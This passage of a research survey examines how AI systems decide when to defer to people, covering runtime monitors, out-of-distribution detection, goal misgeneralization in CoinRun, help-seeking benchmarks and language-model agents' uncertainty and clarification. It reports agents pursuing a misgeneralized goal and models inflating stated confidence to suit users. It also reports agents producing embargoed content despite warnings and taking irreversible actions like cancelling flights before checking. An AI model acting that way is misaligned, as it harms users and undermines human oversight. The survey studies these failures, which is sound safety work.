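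A language test in the same paper shows how a benchmark can count a reasonable decision as an error. A network had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The confidence-based scores accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from a different dataset, based on image captions. That dataset poses the same question, so the network may well have been right about many of the pairs. Accepting those pairs would be a mistake only if the aim were to detect a change of source.

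### Detecting errors instead

If unusual appearance is the wrong target, designers could aim to detect the network's mistakes. A monitor is the component that rejects unsafe predictions while a system is running. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches, and calls this out-of-model-scope detection. A model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is correct, so it depends on the particular network, whereas a standard out-of-distribution benchmark uses the same familiar and foreign images for every network.

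Their example shows how far detecting out-of-distribution photos can differ from detecting errors. A classifier of animals and vehicles was right on 93.7% of ordinary photos. As the researchers brightened the photos in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Nothing in this series marks the point at which the photos become out of distribution. Suppose a designer draws the line at the first step and runs a perfect detector on 1,000 ordinary photos and 1,000 photos brightened by one step. The detector rejects all the brightened photos, including 804 that the classifier got right. It accepts all the ordinary photos, including 63 that the classifier got wrong, so it misses about a quarter of the 259 errors.

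Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 54 combinations of networks and foreign datasets. They report that very good out-of-distribution (OOD) results can give a false impression of safety, and that OOD scores do not identify the monitor that is best at catching errors. Monitors also improved when the researchers fitted them only on training examples that the network got right. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, also aims to catch the network's errors for similar reasons, noting that training data often contain misclassified examples.

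Defenders of OOD benchmarks can reply that novelty is a useful proxy for error. A classifier always mislabels images from a new category, and its accuracy usually falls as inputs drift from the training data, so a detector that responds to novelty will catch many errors. The benchmarks are also easy to build, because researchers can reuse public datasets without collecting new labels, and they make methods easy to compare. The fall in FPR@95 from 60% to 39% on ImageNet is real progress on an important problem.

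Theory gives this defence some support. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that a learner that sees only familiar data cannot always learn to detect unfamiliar data, even when the two never overlap. Detection becomes learnable if a minimum distance separates them, or if one of the two distributions is smooth enough in a certain sense. They suggest that practical methods may work because real data and the benchmarks have properties like these. If so, benchmark results would be a poor guide wherever those properties are missing. For example, two folders that differ by a single file are very close together as inputs, even if that file is the only copy of a will.

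In reply to the proxy argument, Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers with labelled test data don't need a proxy, because they can compute a network's errors directly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitoring to aircraft that land by camera, accepts their view that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for errors. That view seems right for image classifiers, and testing against errors comes closer to what deference needs, since it covers familiar inputs that the network gets wrong.

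Errors are still not quite the right target for a system that serves people. They are defined relative to labels, and labels that researchers collected before the owner's dispute would mark the deletion of her installers as correct. Errors also differ in how much they matter. A passenger doesn't need to know that a car mistook one breed of dog for another. Sometimes the person knows no more than the system, so asking her about a likely error doesn't help. The off-switch game already accounts for these considerations, since Δ is the loss that asking prevents and is zero when the answer could not change the action.

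Other researchers examine the network's internal features to decide whether to trust a prediction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that an image can look valid and produce a confident prediction even when the features the prediction should depend on are absent, and proposes discarding the prediction in that case. Such a check could help with inputs that look familiar, but only if the network relies on the right features. If the file assistant had learned to judge folders by their age instead of by whether they contain installers, an old folder of photographs would have the feature it relies on, and the check would allow the deletion.

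### What a test of goal-relevant novelty would contain

A test of deference would start from actions and the people they affect. It would need these parts:

1. Cases from all four cells, including matched pairs. One version of a folder gains an ordinary file and another gains a will, so that the inputs differ by the same small amount and only one change affects what the owner wants.
2. Answers from the people concerned, who say what they want done in the new situation. They can also say that they don't know, which marks the cases where a question would be useless.
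3. Several kinds of change, such as legal disputes, shared ownership and new file formats, with whole kinds held out. Designers would set every threshold before seeing the held-out kinds, following Lee and Kang's procedure.
4. Far more changed cases than occur in practice, which the researchers then weight back to realistic rates. If 2% of folders involve a change, a natural sample of 1,000 contains only 20, too few to measure a miss rate with much precision.
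5. A record of whether the input contains any clue to the change.

The score should reflect what the person loses from bad actions and from needless questions. In the earlier example with 1,000 folders, suppose the owner loses 50 when a folder she wants is deleted and 5 each time she is asked a question, as in the calculation about new users. The table compares five ways of deciding when to ask.

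| Strategy | Questions | Wanted folders deleted | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Ask about 90 folders at random | 90 | about 18 | about 1,360 |
| Ask about every unusual-looking folder | 90 | 10 | 950 |
| Ask about every folder with goal-relevant novelty | 20 | 0 | 100 |

The perfect novelty detector does barely better than never asking, because most of its questions are about unusual but harmless cases and half the folders that matter look ordinary. If the penalty for losing a folder were 500 instead of 50, however, the detector would avoid nearly half the loss, and always asking would do even better. A test should therefore report results for a range of penalties and rates of change, so that designers can find the results that best match their own system.

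The last strategy cannot work when the input contains no clue. Researchers could find out how well a detector could do by showing the same inputs to people who know the task and asking when they would check with the owner. If these people would ask about the email that mentions a dispute and the detector would not flag it, the detector has room to improve. If they too would delete the folder without asking, a better uncertainty estimate is unlikely to prevent the deletion. The assistant would need another reason to ask, such as being unable to undo the deletion.

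## Reinforcement-learning agents that ask for help

Image benchmarks can show whether a detector flags something new, but not whether asking for help would have improved the result. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward, allows a fuller test because researchers can let the agent hand a decision to a helper and measure whether it does better.

### An agent that runs past the coin

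CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level, avoiding monsters, to reach a coin. In the original version the coin is always at the far right, so an agent can earn full reward in training by learning to run right, without learning anything about coins. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues placed the coin elsewhere, trained agents ran past it to the right-hand wall. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent still plays well, but it pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

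Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help would fix the problem:

1. They trained an agent on ordinary levels with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.
2. They trained a second agent on levels with the coin in random places. It served as the expert, in place of a human supervisor.
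3. They ran the first agent on 1,000 test levels with the coin moved. At every time step, a rule chose between the agent's own action and the expert's.
4. They recorded the reward, which was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise, and the share of steps on which the agent asked.

They did not penalize the agent for asking for help, because the cost of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications. Instead, they compared methods that asked equally often.

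At each step, the agent's network computes a raw score and a probability for every action, then draws an action at random according to the probabilities. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of confidence: the highest probability, the highest raw score, the probability of the action drawn, the raw score of the action drawn, and the entropy of the probabilities. The agent asked for help when the measure fell below a threshold or, in the case of entropy, exceeded it.

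To set the thresholds, the researchers ran the agent on ordinary levels, recorded each measure at every step, and took percentiles. A threshold at the 20th percentile of the highest probability, for example, would make the agent ask on the least confident 20% of steps in familiar play. On the levels with a moved coin, every threshold led the agent to ask on almost exactly the same share of steps as in training. Overall, the agent was about as confident when its goal was wrong as when it was right, and deference fails when uncertainty stays roughly flat like this.

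All five methods still earned more reward than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it became unsure at the wall because the level did not end there as it always had in training.

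Asking for help at the wall probably helped because the expert could lead the agent back. This depends on the mistake being reversible. If a file assistant becomes unsure only after it has emptied a folder, it is too late for asking to help.

### Asking at random

The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a detector of unusual inputs that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of novelty. The version that used the agent's internal features did clearly better than the confidence measures, while the version that used the raw screen image did only slightly better. In the raw images, the coin covers few pixels, and backgrounds, ground colours and monsters vary far more from level to level.

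A much simpler rule, asking for help with a fixed probability at every step whatever was on the screen, did significantly better than all five confidence measures and about as well as the two detectors.

An agent that asks a more capable helper for assistance will usually outperform one that never asks, even if it chooses when to ask at random. For example, if an agent succeeds on 50% of tasks and its helper on 80%, passing a random 30% of tasks to the helper raises the overall success rate to 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 59%. An uncertainty estimate therefore adds value only if it leads to a higher success rate than random asking with the same number of questions.

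Random asking beat the confidence measures in CoinRun. Trinh and colleagues suspect that this was because it gave the agent expert guidance early in the level, before it made its mistake. Suppose, for example, that the agent spends ten steps near the coin. If it asks for help on a random 20% of steps, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting help at least once during those steps. If it asks just as often overall, but mostly at the wall and only 2% of the time near the coin, the chance is 18%.

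The detector that used the agent's features also asked for help throughout the level. But the researchers found no relation between its requests and the appearance of the coin, so its good result doesn't show that it detected the change.

### What the agent's features leave out

To find out how much better an asking rule could be, the researchers used PPO to train two rules directly on the test levels with the expert available, which no designer could do before deployment. One rule received the raw image, and the other only the agent's features. Both did far better than every other method, including random asking. They also did better than the expert playing alone, so the agent must have had some skills that the expert lacked.

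The two rules asked at different times:

| What the rule received | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The rule that received the image had learned to ask about the coin. The other rule tended to ask near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether and how far to jump. The coin was on a ledge in a sizable share of the levels, so asking at ledges is a good strategy for a rule that cannot locate the coin.

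Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. In training, an agent that ignored the coin received as much reward as one that looked for it, so training did not favor keeping that information. If they are right, this is a case of the feature collapse that Li and colleagues found in image classifiers, and neither the five confidence measures nor the feature-based detector could respond to the coin.

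The evidence for this diagnosis is indirect. The researchers inferred what the features contain from how the rule behaved. Training a separate network to locate the coin from the features would have been a more direct test, because a rule trained for reward might ignore a faint trace of the coin if asking at ledges already worked well. The ledge explanation also doesn't fully fit the numbers. Many of the coins are near ledges, so a rule that asks there might be expected to ask more often when the coin is present, but it asked half as often.

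The features were also useful, since a rule based on them alone beat random asking by a wide margin. They contained information about when an expert's action would be valuable that the agent's own confidence did not reflect. The raw image contained more information, including the coin, but the detector that searched it for anything unusual had no information that the coin was relevant and the background was not. The rule that found the coin learned this from rewards on the test levels.

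The experiment covers one game, one training algorithm and an artificial expert that answers instantly at any step. An agent trained on more varied levels might represent the coin, and so might one built on a language model, which has learned from far more varied material. But in other systems too, if training never rewarded a network for detecting a feature of the world, its confidence may not react when that feature changes, even if what people want depends on it.

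This suggests changing the training as well as the asking rule. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that an agent trained to maximise its average reward on a fixed mix of situations can misgeneralize its goal. It proposes minimising the worst-case regret instead, where regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible agent's reward. An agent that always runs right has a large regret on levels with the coin elsewhere, so those levels count heavily even if they are rare. Such training pushes the network to take account of the coin, but only if the designers' level generator can vary the coin's position.

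### A benchmark for yielding control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, tested whether these problems occur beyond CoinRun. It introduced YRC-Bench (for "yielding and requesting control"), which has 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 simulated tasks for a robot arm. In each one, an agent that has mastered the training tasks faces different tasks, and a rule decides at every step whether the agent or an expert acts. The expert is not available for training the rule.

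In the mazes and games, the expert was a second agent trained on the test tasks, and for the robot arm it was a hand-written program, so no humans took part. Unlike in the CoinRun experiment, each step on which the expert acted reduced the reward, by a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. At α = 0 there is no penalty, and at α = 1 an agent that leaves everything to the expert scores about zero. The final score summarises results over several values of α.

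Danesh and colleagues also had to set thresholds without access to the test tasks, so they simulated deployment on the training tasks. A deliberately undertrained copy of the agent stood in for the struggling agent, and the fully trained agent stood in for the expert. They used the threshold that worked best in this simulation for the real test. The method requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks, and the researchers left out environments where they could not make the simulation resemble the test closely enough.

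In a comparison of 23 methods that evaluated more than 2,600 rules for when to ask, no method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a rate chosen by the same rehearsal, was among the strongest methods and beat more sophisticated ones in several environments.

To find out why the methods fell short, the researchers replaced one part at a time with an ideal version. Choosing thresholds using the real test conditions instead of the rehearsal improved results little, except in CoinRun and one other environment. Using rules trained on the test tasks improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. In most environments, then, the main limit was the kind of rule, because comparing a single number to a threshold was too simple even with a well-chosen threshold.

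The benchmark also repeated the comparison between images and features. In 15 of the 19 environments, rules trained on the test tasks did better with the raw observations than with only the agent's features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues take this to mean that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't acquire uncertainty information that a rule can easily use. This supports the CoinRun diagnosis in a broader range of settings, though the advantage of raw observations shrank in structured environments where the features were already rich.

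In YRC-Bench, confidence measures significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, whereas in Trinh and colleagues' experiment the detector did better. The difference may lie in the type of change. The test levels of YRC-Bench's video games are harder versions of the training levels, and CoinRun's coin does not move to an unexpected place. An agent that can't manage a difficult jump may well be unsure about it, but an agent with the wrong goal has no such difficulty to make it unsure. The comparison may also be unfair to the detector. The YRC-Bench researchers left it at its default settings, and in their appendix they describe it as yielding control when its novelty score is low, the reverse of their description in the main text.

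### Calling on a language model

Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, replaced the expert with a language model. Their agent learned with PPO to cross a frozen lake, a grid on which some squares are holes. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for falling into a hole, which ended the attempt. At every step, the researchers ran the agent's network 100 times with Monte Carlo dropout and added the average entropy of the runs to the disagreement among them. If the total exceeded a threshold, a language model chose the move. It received the agent's position, the goal's position, the contents of the squares up to two steps away in each direction, and the agent's own suggestion.

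On new maps of the size used in training, help from language models brought no gain. On 8 × 8 maps, the agent earned 0.79 on average alone, 0.79 with help from the best language models, and 0.71 with help from a model of 3 billion weights. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, chose the move on about half or more of the steps and almost always repeated the agent's suggestion.

An agent trained on 8 × 8 maps scored at most 0.01 on smaller maps by itself. With help from a language model with 32 billion parameters, it scored 0.95 on 4 × 4 maps, 0.87 on 5 × 5, 0.69 on 6 × 6 and 0.58 on 7 × 7.

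However, the uncertainty exceeded the threshold at every step in all of these tests. The language model made every decision, so a rule that always asked would have produced the same result. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether dropout can identify the right moments to ask for help. The uncertainty may also have risen for some reason other than the maps being unfamiliar. On 7 × 7 maps with the 32-billion-weight model, it never exceeded the threshold on the validation maps but exceeded it at every step on the test maps, although both sets were random maps of the same kind. A single fixed threshold would be unlikely to produce that difference.

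Monteiro and colleagues did not test random asking. They argue that the agent and the language model succeed together where each fails alone, but they report results for the language model alone only on maps of the training size. They do show that the helper's ability matters a great deal. With models of 3 to 14 billion weights, an agent that asked at every step earned between 0 and 0.07 on the smaller maps.

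### Uncertainty heads for robot policies

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) included random asking in their score in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. They tested SmolVLA, a network that takes camera images, a written instruction and the position of a robot arm and outputs movements, on simulated household tasks such as moving objects.

Their method adds an uncertainty estimate, which they call a head, to a network without retraining it. Each head is a Gaussian process on the network's features, as in deep kernel learning. Its variance measures how well the network's training demonstrations cover a situation, and doesn't take into account whether the robot succeeded there. They compared two heads with the disagreement between two separately trained networks. One head used features from the part of the network that processes images and language, and the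 other used features from the part that chooses movements.

A stronger network of the same design, trained on more demonstrations, stood in for a human helper. For each task, the researchers considered 50 starting positions and passed the most uncertain cases to the helper before the robot began. Their score is 0 if this does no better than passing on the same number of cases at random, and 1 if it matches a ranking made with hindsight. The table also includes a crude alternative that only counts each task's demonstrations.

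| Method | All tasks together | Within each task | Within each task, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head on the movement part | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Head on the image and language part | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Disagreement between two networks | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Number of demonstrations per task | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |

When all the cases were ranked together, uncertainty was a much better guide than chance. But counting demonstrations did just as well, so the estimates mostly reflected which tasks the robot had practised. This is useful when a robot meets a new task and nobody has a count of its demonstrations, although new tasks are the easiest kind of novelty to detect. Within a single task, uncertainty was barely better than random referral.

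Part of the reason is that the same robot starting from the same position sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails by chance, which accounted for about 44% of the variation in outcomes in the later test. Even a ranking based on how much the helper had improved the result in an earlier run scored only 0.27 within tasks. The two heads also performed about as well as the two networks' disagreement and scored situations up to about 50 times faster.

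The last column comes from a further experiment with newly trained networks, in which the researchers altered the inputs, for instance by blacking out the camera on the robot's wrist or rewording the instruction. This time, uncertainty identified which cases within a task were worth passing to the helper. The gains came from the helper having trained with the same kinds of alteration. With the wrist camera blacked out, the helper succeeded 50% of the time and the original robot never did. When the researchers moved the main camera, both did badly, so asking was pointless. When they partly hid the target object, the helper did worse than the robot.

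Keller and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity is not the same as harm, and one of their tests bears directly on goal-relevant novelty. They changed the instruction while the robot was working and measured how well two signals separated the new instruction from the original. The head on the movement part had an AUROC of 0.95 for a strongly reworded instruction but 0.78 for one negated with "do not". The AUROC for disagreement between two networks fell from 0.90 to 0.63. Both signals were weaker for the negation, even though it reverses the action the person wants and rewording leaves that action unchanged. These figures come from only two starting positions per task, but the likely reason is general. A negated instruction shares nearly all its words with the original, so its features stay close to those of the demonstrations.

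The heads did better with unfamiliar combinations. When the instruction belonged to another task and named objects that were not in the scene, each input was familiar by itself, and heads that used only one input did no better than chance. The head on the movement part had an AUROC of 1.00, so features that combine several inputs can reveal a mismatch between what the person asked for and what the robot sees. A robot could sensibly ask about such a mismatch. However, Keller and colleagues tested only referral before the task began, not a handover partway through, and they did not penalize use of the helper's time.

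## Language-model agents that decide when to ask

The robots and game characters in the previous experiments could hand over control, but they could not explain what they were unsure about. A language model can ask its user a question and use the answer. Developers now run such models as agents, which work through a task in steps and call tools such as a web search or a file system.

Suppose the file assistant is one of these agents and its owner writes, "Clear out the old project." The assistant could be unsure which project she means and whether another program still uses the files. A good deferral rule would have it ask her which project she means, since she can answer at once, and look up whether the files are in use, since she may not know.

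### Four signals and what they measure

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. The simplest uncertainty signal combines the probabilities of the tokens it chose. This signal can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than meaning, since a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which are the same answer. The signal works better for agents that choose from a fixed set of commands, but it doesn't show why an agent is uncertain. If an assistant gives a 50% probability to deleting folder A and 50% to deleting folder B, the user's request may fit both folders, or the assistant may not know which one holds the project the user named.

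Researchers can also run the model several times and measure how much its answers vary, usually after grouping answers that mean the same thing. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that actions are harder to group. Two different database queries may return the same result, and the same command may have different effects after the files have changed. Measuring variation also won't reveal a misreading that the model makes every time. If all ten runs take "old" to mean "untouched for a year", they agree, even if the owner meant "finished".

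One remedy is to have the model write out several interpretations of the request and compare them. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) reports that this detects ambiguous questions slightly better than comparing answers does (AUROC 0.633 against 0.609) and uses 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. Both scores are closer to chance (0.5) than to perfect detection (1.0).

A developer can also ask the model for a confidence figure, which works with any model and adds little computation. This is the easiest signal to focus on what the user wants, because the developer can ask separately how clear the request is and how likely the next action is to work. However, the figure is generated text, and Lin and colleagues' survey of earlier research finds that models tend to give high, round numbers and that the explanations they write do not always reflect what produced their answers.

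The fourth signal comes from a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes text. A probe estimates whatever its training labels mark, so one trained on right and wrong answers to factual questions estimates doubt about facts. Probes have also identified unanswerable questions, so the activations contain information that the output may not show. A designer could train a probe on clear and unclear requests, but would need access to the model's activations, which many commercial developers do not give.

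The designer would also have to decide what counts as unclear. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that earlier work on separating ambiguity from ignorance relies on a definition of ambiguity from outside the model. A token probability doesn't show whether the model's uncertainty is about what the user wants or about something else.

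### Confidence over a long task

Lin and colleagues classify 120 papers by the source of the uncertainty, the method for estimating or using it, and the stage of the agent's work. The five sources are ambiguous requests, missing knowledge, unreliable tools, errors carried over from earlier steps, and false agreement between agents that share mistakes. Each calls for a different response. An agent can ask the user to clear up an ambiguous request, but it needs to search for missing knowledge and double-check an unreliable tool. A single confidence score isn't enough for the agent to choose among these responses.

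An agent can be well calibrated at every step and badly calibrated about the whole task. Suppose a task requires two steps to succeed, each succeeds half the time, and the agent gives each a 50% chance. Multiplying these figures gives the task a 25% chance. But if one hidden fact makes both steps succeed or both fail, the task succeeds half the time. If the fact that makes the first step succeed makes the second fail, the task never succeeds.

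Their evaluation protocol therefore has the agent state, at every step, the chance that the whole task will succeed. When the task is over, the researchers compare these forecasts with the outcome, separately for early and late steps because overconfidence at one stage can cancel underconfidence at another. They also compare the forecasts with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken.

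In the first test, a model with 32 billion weights answered 300 questions that each required several look-ups. Its forecasts were 17 percentage points below the actual success rate at the first step and 32 points above it at the sixth. Recalibrating all the forecasts together cut the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, answered 72% of the same questions correctly, compared with 66% for the first model, but it was overconfident at every step, with an overall calibration error of 0.248.

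The longer test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a limit of 50 steps. The AUROC figures in the table measure how well each signal separates successful attempts from failed ones.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 51% | 32% |
| Forecast minus actual success rate, steps 1–10 | −0.12 | +0.30 |
| Forecast minus actual success rate, steps 41–50 | +0.42 | +0.83 |
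| AUROC of the agent's forecast | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| AUROC of the step count | 0.755 | 0.768 |
| Stated confidence in the first wrong action | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Tasks completed after a wrong action | 10% | 8% |

Counting steps predicted success far better than the agents' own forecasts did. Llama's forecasts were worse than chance, so a rule that asked for help when its forecasts were low would have tended to pick out the attempts that were going well. Step count is also a poor basis for asking, because it predicts failure only as failing attempts run towards the 50-step limit, when little time is left to use any help.

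The first wrong action came about a third of the way through an attempt for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama. Llama's confidence in that action was about the same as in an ordinary one, so a confidence threshold would not have singled it out. The agent later undid the damage in about six cases out of ten, but it seldom finished the task in the remaining steps. Both models were small, and Lin and colleagues tested Gemini only on the short questions, so stronger agents may do better on long tasks.

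A high AUROC on long tasks can also be misleading. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) multiplied together GPT-5.1's stated confidence at each step of ALFWorld tasks. The product predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the prompt. Replacing the stated confidence with random numbers gave an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94. A product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every step, so it mostly measures the length of the attempt.

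### Handing steps to a larger model

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, tested whether token probabilities can pick out the individual steps on which an agent needs help. Their agent uses a small model by default and follows this procedure at each step:

1. The small model writes out its reasoning and then chooses an action.
2. The system scores the action by how improbable its tokens were. With L tokens, the score is u = −(1/L) Σ log p(token), which the researchers call perplexity.
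3. If u exceeds a threshold, the system discards the action, and a larger model reasons from scratch and chooses one instead.

To set the threshold, they ran the small model on 100 practice tasks and chose the value at which it would have called the larger model about five times per task. They then tested the agent on 400 ALFWorld tasks and 200 tasks in MiniGrid, where it must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table shows the share of tasks completed with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the larger one.

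| Who chose the actions | ALFWorld | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Small model, with random steps handed over | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Small model, with high-perplexity steps handed over | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| Larger model alone | 78.3% | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, the agent handed over about 15% of its steps to the larger model and did as well as the larger model alone. But handing over steps at random produced about 70% of the improvement. The 3.8-point gap between using perplexity and choosing at random is not much larger than the margin of error, though Piatrashyn and colleagues report that perplexity beat random hand-over with every pair of models they tried.

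The timing of the requests suggests why the gap is small. On ALFWorld, the agent called the larger model mostly late in its attempts, which the researchers explain by the small model becoming less sure as it gets deeper into a failing attempt. The CoinRun agent had the same problem, becoming unsure only at the wall, after it had passed the coin.

Averaging over tokens may also hide uncertainty about a single token. If one token in a command has a probability of 0.5 and the rest are certain, perplexity is 0.17 for a four-token command but 0.03 for a twenty-token one, although the choice is equally uncertain. A long command to delete one of two folders could therefore stay under a threshold that a short one would exceed.

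ReDAct is evidence about asking a more capable model, which differs from deferring to a person. GPT-5.2 may be better at carrying out a task, but it has no more information than the small model about what the user wants, and the goals of these tasks were fully stated. A program can also easily answer five calls per task, but over 400 tasks they would interrupt a person 2,000 times. The researchers set a new threshold for each environment, so the experiment does not show how the score performs in an environment without a tuned threshold.

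### What broad pretraining changes

A language model learns from far more varied material than the classifiers and game agents of earlier sections, so fewer situations are truly new to it. An assistant trained only on folder records has not learned any connection between old installers and a legal dispute. A language model has probably processed many texts about disputes and evidence, so an email about the owner's quarrel with a seller could lead it to ask before deleting the installers. It can also describe an unfamiliar folder in words, which lets the owner correct its description as well as its plan. ReDAct supports this view, since its small models completed about two thirds of the household tasks without special training.

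Pretraining also gives a system's components a common source of error. Reward models fine-tuned from the same base model disagree too little, and so do repeated answers from one language model, because the answers come from the same weights. Adding a second agent to check the first may not help. Lin and colleagues warn that agents with shared training histories can agree because they make the same mistakes.

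Later training can also distort confidence. Developers tune most assistants on human preferences, and Lin and colleagues cite evidence that this makes stated confidence less reliable and more inflated, and that models adjust the confidence they state to what the user seems to prefer. An agent might then state higher confidence to an impatient owner and ask her fewer questions, even though she is also less likely to check the result. If the raters disliked questions, the same training would teach the model not to ask.

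There is little evidence on whether a signal tuned on one kind of task works on another. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether probes trained on factual questions can predict which of an agent's actions are wrong. In their own tests, the most informative signal changed with the task and the model. They describe one encouraging result: Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which fits a simple model to features of an agent's whole run, gave useful confidence estimates across eight benchmarks. But a score based on the whole run comes too late for the agent to ask a human before a harmful step.

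### Unclear requests

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to incomplete requests into asking a question, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of noticing the missing information. Stating an assumption is often the best choice when the product is a report, because the reader can reject the assumption and request another version. It does not protect the user when the agent goes on to do something that can't be undone, such as permanently deleting a folder.

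Matsnev directly tested whether agents ask when they should by removing details from half the tasks in two simulations. A shopping request might omit the colour, and a household instruction might become "put a mug somewhere". At each step the agent stated its confidence in its next action and separately rated how incomplete the request was, from 0 for fully specified to 1 for missing critical details. Its instructions were to ask whenever the incompleteness rating reached a threshold, and if it asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version. Averaged over five models, adding the separate rating improved a combined score for asking when necessary and only then by 73% on the household tasks, compared with a prompt that requested a single confidence figure.

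The best threshold depended on the model. The table shows the household tasks.

| Threshold | GPT-5.1: incomplete requests it asked about | GPT-5.1: questions that were needed | DeepSeek-v3.2: incomplete requests it asked about | DeepSeek-v3.2: questions that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 90% | 98% | 55% |
| 0.50 | 48% | 94% | 93% | 59% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 99% | 98% | 80% |

A designer who tuned the threshold on DeepSeek would choose 0.75, but at that threshold GPT-5.1 would almost never ask. How often GPT-5.1 asked also depended on the task. At a threshold of 0.5, it asked a question in response to roughly 48% of incomplete household requests but only about 11% of incomplete shopping requests. In the shopping simulation, only 27% of its questions concerned incomplete requests, compared with about 50% if it had asked at random. This may be partly because even complete shopping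 requests leave some details unspecified. A designer could reset the threshold for each model and kind of task, but that requires examples of the task, which an unfamiliar situation doesn't provide.

Studies also find that models differ in how much they ask. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from long tasks and gave the agents a simulated user to question. GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed in 38% of the trials that included questions, while the Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little. Even when they could ask questions, the agents did not perform as well as they did with complete instructions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompting alone led models either to ask about every request or to ask vague questions that failed to recover the missing detail.

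One proposal is to train models in when to ask and what to ask together, with a separate reward for each. The first reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous. The second measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives some evidence that training helps. On programming tasks, a model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's results with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Asking more questions often didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

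*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) has tool-using agents choose questions by how much the answers would reveal about the user's intentions. This can still lead them to ask the wrong question. Suppose the file assistant does not know which of four archive formats its owner prefers, and also estimates a 10% chance that a folder holds something she treasures. Asking about the format yields 2 bits of information, and asking about the folder only 0.47. But with the payoffs used earlier, asking about the folder prevents an average loss of 5, while the format hardly matters to her. Lin and colleagues therefore want agents to estimate how much a question would improve the outcome, which is what Δ measures in the off-switch game.

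*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of restraint. It has 263 pairs of tasks, set in simulated environments with working tools. The two versions of a task differ in one detail, such as a missing instruction or a record that contradicts another, so that acting is right in one version and wrong in the other. These are close to the matched pairs needed to test goal-relevant novelty. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the first version and refuses or asks in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

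The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. No model passed more than 53% on ambiguous instructions. On average, models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks where they should have acted and held back in 59% of those where they should not have. Greater skill at the tasks did not make models better at holding back, and in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families newer versions became better at acting but worse at holding back. The benchmark counts both refusals and questions as holding back, so it does not show how often agents asked. Some of the models are no longer the newest.

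A better uncertainty estimate would not prevent all of these failures. In tasks where the warning appeared only after the agent had begun, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the warning. GPT-5.4, for example, repeated a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An agent may have enough broad knowledge to recognise such a warning and still not stop.

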